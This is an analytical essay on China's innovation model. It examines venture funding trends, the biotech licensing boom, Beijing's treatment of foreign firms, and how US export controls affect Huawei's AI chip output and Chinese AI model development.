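In April 2025, Groenewegen-Lau argued in *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model* that China was running short of the investors entrepreneurs need, those who can afford to lose their money. Venture capital investment in China had fallen 32 percent in 2024, to $33 billion, according to the investment website Crunchbase. American companies received $178 billion and European ones $51 billion. As recently as 2020, China's venture market had been one and a half times the size of Europe's. China was still producing about two new unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion)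 a month, but that was only 40 percent of the American rate.

He sees the retreat of foreign investors as a key cause. They had brought advice as well as money, and they expected to cash out through US listings. From about 2020 Beijing insisted that strategic technology companies stay in Chinese hands, which effectively ended the ride-hailing company Didi's US listing in 2021. In 2025 Washington barred American venture capitalists from investing in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. But his totals don't separate foreign from domestic money, and he also mentions Beijing's regulatory crackdown and weak economic growth, either of which could deter Chinese investors too.

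The state has increased its own investment. Companies owned by the central government put 40 percent of their 2024 investment into emerging technologies, five percentage points more than in 2023, and Beijing pledged a fund of one trillion yuan (€127 billion). Groenewegen-Lau expects political considerations to decide where such money goes. In his testimony to the USCC two months later, *How China’s Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* (2025), he added that state funds often demand local jobs and tax revenue and have less tolerance for failure. DeepSeek, the AI company whose success had revived optimism about Chinese start-ups, got its money mainly from a hedge fund set up by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Groenewegen-Lau predicted that the number of tech unicorns would "continue to decline".

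For some months the data supported his view. KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong, driven by AI* (2025) put venture investment in all of Asia at just $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. But according to KPMG (2026), China alone attracted $22.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $35.1 billion in the second, while Europe attracted $26.0 billion and $25.6 billion. China thus passed Europe in the second quarter, though the United States, at $144.9 billion, was still far ahead of both. The 2026 figures are not directly comparable with his $33 billion, because KPMG's data and Crunchbase's are different series.

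Chinese AI companies have also been moving to go public. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, cited media reports in July that Moonshot and DeepSeek were preparing to list. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was about to close a funding round that valued it at just over $30 billion. KPMG describes an active listing market in Hong Kong for the third quarter, with AI, semiconductor and robotics companies in the pipeline. Mainland exchanges were more selective, particularly about sensitive technologies.

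None of these figures is a count of new unicorns, so they test his forecast only indirectly. The count is also an awkward measure, because a company stops being a unicorn when it lists, so a wave of successful listings would lower it. Still, Chinese start-ups raised much more money in 2026 than his article would have led a reader to expect.

He may have been more accurate about the rest of the market. Three companies, DeepSeek, ByteDance and StepFun, took $12.9 billion of the second quarter's $35.1 billion. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, described AI in May as outperforming within a broader venture slowdown. Chinese figures for the first three quarters, which cover equity investment more widely, are consistent with this. According to TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%*, total investment rose 27.5 percent to 936 billion yuan, while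 investment in AI and robotics rose 212 percent to more than 400 billion. If both percentages refer to the amounts invested, investment outside AI and robotics fell by at least a tenth.

The evidence on chips is mixed. US rules have shut out American venture money, but KPMG also reports that demand for alternatives in strategic technologies has supported new companies in China. The figures don't show how much of the new money comes from the state. Groenewegen-Lau's argument depends on that share, since he never claimed that Beijing would run out of funds.

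### The drug industry as a counterexample

Groenewegen-Lau's own 2025 testimony provides the best evidence against a weak middle, because it clearly shows Chinese drug research reaching buyers. He reports that Western companies signed licensing deals for Chinese drugs worth a record $41.5 billion in 2024, 66 percent more than the year before, and that large pharmaceutical companies were finding 28 percent of their new innovative drugs in China. He also credits the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges with narrowing the "valley of death" between research and sales through reforms that let biotech companies list before they have any revenue.

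The boom has continued. MERICS's *AstraZeneca’s R&D bet makes China a pharma innovation hub* describes AstraZeneca's plan, announced in January 2026, to invest $15 billion in China through 2030. The British company's deals with one Chinese partner, CSPC, grew from $2.1 billion in 2024 to $18.5 billion in 2026.

A lack of novelty limits the challenge. According to the testimony, only 10.5 percent of the drugs that Chinese companies licensed out were first in their class, and the rest refined known targets. Groenewegen-Lau describes this as one part frontier science to four parts fast follower, but by his own figures there were more than eight fast followers for each first-in-class drug. *The Wrong Lens* (Senz and Zhu, 2026) likewise attributes much of the surge to extreme competition, which produces speed and volume but also duplication and uneven innovation.

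In 71 percent of the 2024 deals, the drug had not got beyond the first phase of human trials. Chinese companies were selling this early partly because private biotech funding at home had fallen to a seven-year low and partly because China accounts for less than 5 percent of the world biotech market. The foreign buyer then helps pay to develop the molecule into a product. The licensing boom can be seen as a way around the gap in the innovation chain, and it works because foreign companies are willing to help fund that development. In a report on Chinese biotechnology, MERICS similarly finds that the country's research has run ahead of domestic demand and needs overseas markets and investors.

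Chip companies can't count on the same help, because the controls and the investment ban keep away many of the obvious foreign partners. So a Chinese start-up with a new lithography light source has to find its funding and customers mostly at home.

### What foreign firms are for

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter compare the position of foreign companies in China to seats on a plane. Their 2025 report draws on surveys, interviews and a conference with European companies, so it mostly reflects those companies' experience. Companies with strategic technology far ahead of any Chinese equivalent sit in "business class", and Beijing may offer them full ownership of their Chinese operations, cheap land, tax breaks and better support in patent disputes. Companies with less strategic products, such as consumer goods, sit in "economy class", where officials are fairly indifferent to them but welcome the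 jobs and taxes.

The "cargo hold" is for companies whose technology is strategic but no longer ahead. Beijing lets them decline or pushes them out so that their market share goes to Chinese rivals. A company can move there straight from business class, because its technology is still strategic after it loses its lead. This may happen even before the lead is entirely gone. Once officials decide that a local product is "good enough", they may favor it in the market to give the Chinese company the scale it needs to improve.

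This is in tension with his advice on finance. In April 2025 he urged China to return to a more international investment climate, and in his testimony he treats foreign money as critical to China's biotech companies. Yet the playbook he and Gunter describe gives a strategic foreign company good reason to hold back its best technology. European firms in the chip supply chain increasingly do so, to protect their lead and because they expect tighter controls.

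Foreign governments now decide much of what chip technology China can buy abroad. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter write that China is "desperate" for foreign semiconductor technology but often can't get it. ASML would clearly be in business class in their scheme, but it is not allowed to sell China its best machines. The company faces a risk from Beijing as well as Washington on the older DUV machines it can still sell. If Chinese officials follow the playbook, they could start steering fabs toward Aishengna's machine well before it is as good as ASML's.

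## What the controls do to China's AI computing power

Groenewegen-Lau appears to have taken no public position on AI compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models. Rebecca Arcesati covers artificial intelligence at MERICS. His written testimony to the USCC in June 2025 is about biotechnology, and his op-ed *From 5G to NearLink* is about Europe's digital dependence on China.

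Groenewegen-Lau expects China to do well at mass-producing things that others have already invented, and AI chips are among them. Huawei acknowledges that its Ascend chips are worse than Nvidia's and plans to compensate by making very many of them. If he is right, that plan should have a fair chance of working.

### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the plan is failing. He wrote the paper in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He forecasts the performance of each chip and the number of chips separately, because the computing power a company produces in a year is the product of the two.

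McGuire takes performance figures from the companies' published roadmaps. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and by the second half of 2027 it should be seventeen times as powerful. Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has less processing power on paper than the 910C it follows. McGuire suspects this is because SMIC, which is stuck at 7 nanometers, cannot make the 910C in quantity, but Huawei does not give a reason in its roadmap. The published figures may also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, since DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100.

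McGuire's high scenario for the number of chips is deliberately generous to Huawei. It starts at twice the highest public estimate of Huawei's output for 2025. He assumes Nvidia's output grows by half each year, more slowly than it did in 2025.

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's chips as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
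| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Huawei's chip output rises fivefold in two years, but its share of compute falls by more than half. The two percentage columns imply that an average Nvidia chip provides as much compute as about four Huawei chips in 2025, seven in 2026 and twenty in 2027. At the 2027 ratio, 80 million Huawei chips, a hundred times the generous figure for 2025, would provide only about 40 percent of Nvidia's total.

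Even with a falling share, Huawei's yearly production still grows severalfold in this scenario. A hospital or an army that wants to run existing models would notice that increase more than the widening gap with Nvidia. A company trying to build the best model in the world has a harder time, because McGuire estimates that the compute used for a leading training run grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, or nearly eighteenfold over two years. Huawei's output grows far more slowly than that, even in his high scenario.

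McGuire is not neutral, since he served on the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote the 2022 controls. He also compares two companies rather than two countries, which leaves out Chinese designers such as Cambricon and American companies, such as Google, that design their own AI chips. But his assumptions favor Huawei so heavily that moderate errors would not overturn the result.

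### How many chips Huawei makes

The US Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was far lower, at no more than 200,000 AI chips for all of China. By McGuire's conversion, that would equal a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 chips.

People disagree partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and packaging. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of memory. By this estimate, the December 2024 memory rule was holding back more finished chips than the lithography controls were.

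Many of the dies were foreign too, since TSMC made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the US rules. Each 910C uses two dies, so that stock would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips if Huawei could get the memory. Huawei also stockpiled foreign memory before the controls took effect, as the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes. An Ascend chip finished in 2025 could therefore consist largely of Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory, from stocks that China cannot easily replace.

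McGuire's figures for 2026 are forecasts, and no reliable count of Huawei's output that year seems to be public. *The Lithography Loophole*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in June 2026, still described Huawei's production as a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. This is consistent with the gap McGuire forecast but does not confirm its size.

### From chips to models

Three of Groenewegen-Lau's colleagues, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, wrote his institute's fullest study of the subject, *China’s Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They divide AI into layers: chips, the software frameworks that developers use to build models, and the models and their applications. They find China weakest in chips and strongest in models and applications.

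Chinese companies can design respectable AI chips, but they all compete for SMIC's limited 7-nanometer capacity, and Huawei has access to as much as 70 percent of it. Software is a further obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it easy to move code from one Nvidia chip to another. Huawei's alternative, CANN, crashed often, and a model written for one of Huawei's Ascend chips could need significant changes to run on the next. DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C inadequate for training. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million of its weakened H20 chips in China, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips at lower prices.

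Huawei has responded mainly by wiring more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs to rival an Nvidia system with 72 chips. This takes far more electricity, which China has in abundance, but it also uses up scarce chips.

Chips have received more state support than AI models but have had weaker results. The national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase and 204 billion in its second, and the government announced a third phase of 340 billion in 2024. Model developers got much less direct help, mostly local vouchers that typically covered 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs. Groenewegen-Lau's doubts about state-directed entrepreneurship suggest that Chinese technology does best where the state is least involved. But the export controls also hit chips hardest, while model developers could draw freely on published research and open software from abroad,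 so comparing chips with models cannot separate the effects of Chinese and American policy.

According to the study, up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources stood unused, which Chang and colleagues attribute to hype among companies and local governments. A country can have idle processors and a shortage at the same time if the processors are of the wrong kind or in the wrong places. Training works best with thousands of good chips in a single location, so half-empty data centers scattered across many cities are much less useful. *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* describes Beijing's plan for a national network of computing hubs, but those hubs would still need suitable chips. National totals, including McGuire's, probably overstate the computing power a Chinese AI company can use.

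### Beijing's choice over the H200

When Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing compromised between getting more compute now and preserving demand for Chinese chips. In January 2026 it allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order about 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. It steered smaller companies, whose needs were less acute, toward chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

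McGuire calculates that three million H200s would amount to about 9 percent of Nvidia's total compute for 2026, so the 400,000 ordered would be a little over 1 percent. In his high scenario, Huawei's entire output for the year equals 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The three companies therefore ordered the equivalent of about 30 percent of what Huawei might make in 2026, or more if Huawei made less. The chips had been ordered but not necessarily delivered, and US security reviews reportedly delayed some shipments.

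Chang calls Beijing's decision "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions". She is right that Beijing would hardly have allowed the purchases if Huawei could have supplied those companies. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, also said imports could relieve the pressure.

The limits on imports are harder to explain, but protecting domestic suppliers is a better explanation than bargaining. McGuire thought that China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, yet Beijing did not buy freely once it had permission for the H200. Protection does little for Huawei's immediate sales, because the company could probably sell every chip it makes anyway. It matters more for Huawei's CANN software, which will improve only if people use it and report what breaks. A developer with enough Nvidia chips has no reason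 to do that. Although they do not apply the idea to Nvidia, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter describe a similar approach, in which officials favor a local product before it is fully competitive.

Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales ease China's shortage in the short term but do not seem to change its push for domestic chips. One aim of the sales was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. That may work for a while with the three giants, but Beijing is choosing which companies become dependent and for how long.

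### Why the models are close anyway

Despite these numbers, Chang and colleagues found by mid-2025 that China was closing in on the United States in AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which volunteers compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots, five of the top 20 entries in March 2025 were Chinese, and the highest, DeepSeek's R1, was sixth. That month R1 also came second to OpenAI's o3-mini in Chinese-language tests by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark group. These rankings are too old to show how wide the gap is now, but they were remarkably good for an industry with so little domestic compute.

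Part of the explanation is efficiency. DeepSeek reported training with only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and Chang and colleagues explain how it did so by combining known techniques. DeepSeek divided its model into many "experts" and activated only a few for each piece of text, so most of the model is idle at any moment. It stored numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. It also compressed the information the model keeps about earlier text and wrote its own scheme for moving data between chips. There is some dispute about the true cost, and DeepSeek reportedly had access to another 10,000 older Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them on many more chips.

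Chinese companies also have access to much more computing power than Chinese-made chips provide, and estimates of Huawei's production leave out the American chips they buy or rent. DeepSeek could legally buy the H800 until Washington banned it in October 2023, and the Institute for Progress counted pending Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million H20s. The rules McGuire describes allow Chinese companies to rent American chips through cloud providers, and some companies obtain smuggled chips.

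Chinese developers can also learn from other people's models. Several built on the architecture of Llama, which the American company Meta released openly. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which saves them much of the work of discovering what is effective. American politicians regard some of this as theft. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* covers a hearing they held on it. It is unclear how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, they could stay close behind American developers indefinitely but find it hard to overtake them.

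Benchmarks also don't measure how well a company can serve its models to users, which is where scarce compute hurts most. A company trains a model once but has to run it for every user. In February 2025 SuperCLUE tested platforms that offered DeepSeek's R1. Many Chinese platforms answered slowly, cut their answers off or failed to answer, and two American companies, Perplexity and together.ai, did best. That test is old, but in 2026 the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that Chinese labs lack the compute to serve their models to the world. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper.

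### Whether the controls work

McGuire concludes that the controls work and should stay. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise expects compute to be decisive in the AI contest. Alan Estevez, who ran the export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, sets a more modest standard in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He says officials never expected a huge gap in AI and wanted to "sustain as big a gap as we could". Even a small gap would meet that standard, and it is hard to imagine a result that would not, short of China taking the lead.

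McGuire also points out that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, which he attributes mainly to China's lack of chips. The shortage must explain part of the gap. But Chang and colleagues note that China's cloud market is much smaller, partly because Chinese businesses are slower to adopt public cloud services, so Chinese companies would probably have spent less even without the controls.

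The opposing view is that the controls speed up substitution. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that they made China intensify its heavily subsidized chip development, which could produce technology that leapfrogs the current state of the art. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a remark that ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* takes as its starting point. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, and Nvidia's own roadmap is the best evidence against his claim. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more carefully that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It recommends adding other controls, such as limits on access to AI models.

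Both sides can be right about the facts, because the controls can leave China with less compute this year and also give it a stronger reason to build an industry that needs no foreign supplier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the congressional hearing that the controls are no "panacea" but "have bought us some time". The risk of pushing China to replace foreign chips with its own may have been a good argument against imposing the controls, but it is a much weaker argument for removing them now, since China's push for self-reliance continued after Washington reopened H200 sales.

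The effect of the controls also depends on whether they cover chips or chipmaking equipment, since a lithography machine sold to China can make chips for years, while an H200 is only one chip. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese manufacturers are upgrading older ASML machines to make 7-nanometer chips, and objects that ASML still sells and services equipment in China. The American Enterprise Institute likewise regards immersion DUV machines as the critical gap in the 2022 rules. If they are right, China's substitution so far has relied heavily on equipment that the controls failed to cover, and McGuire's forecasts for Huawei depend a good deal on whether the US and Dutch governments close that gap.
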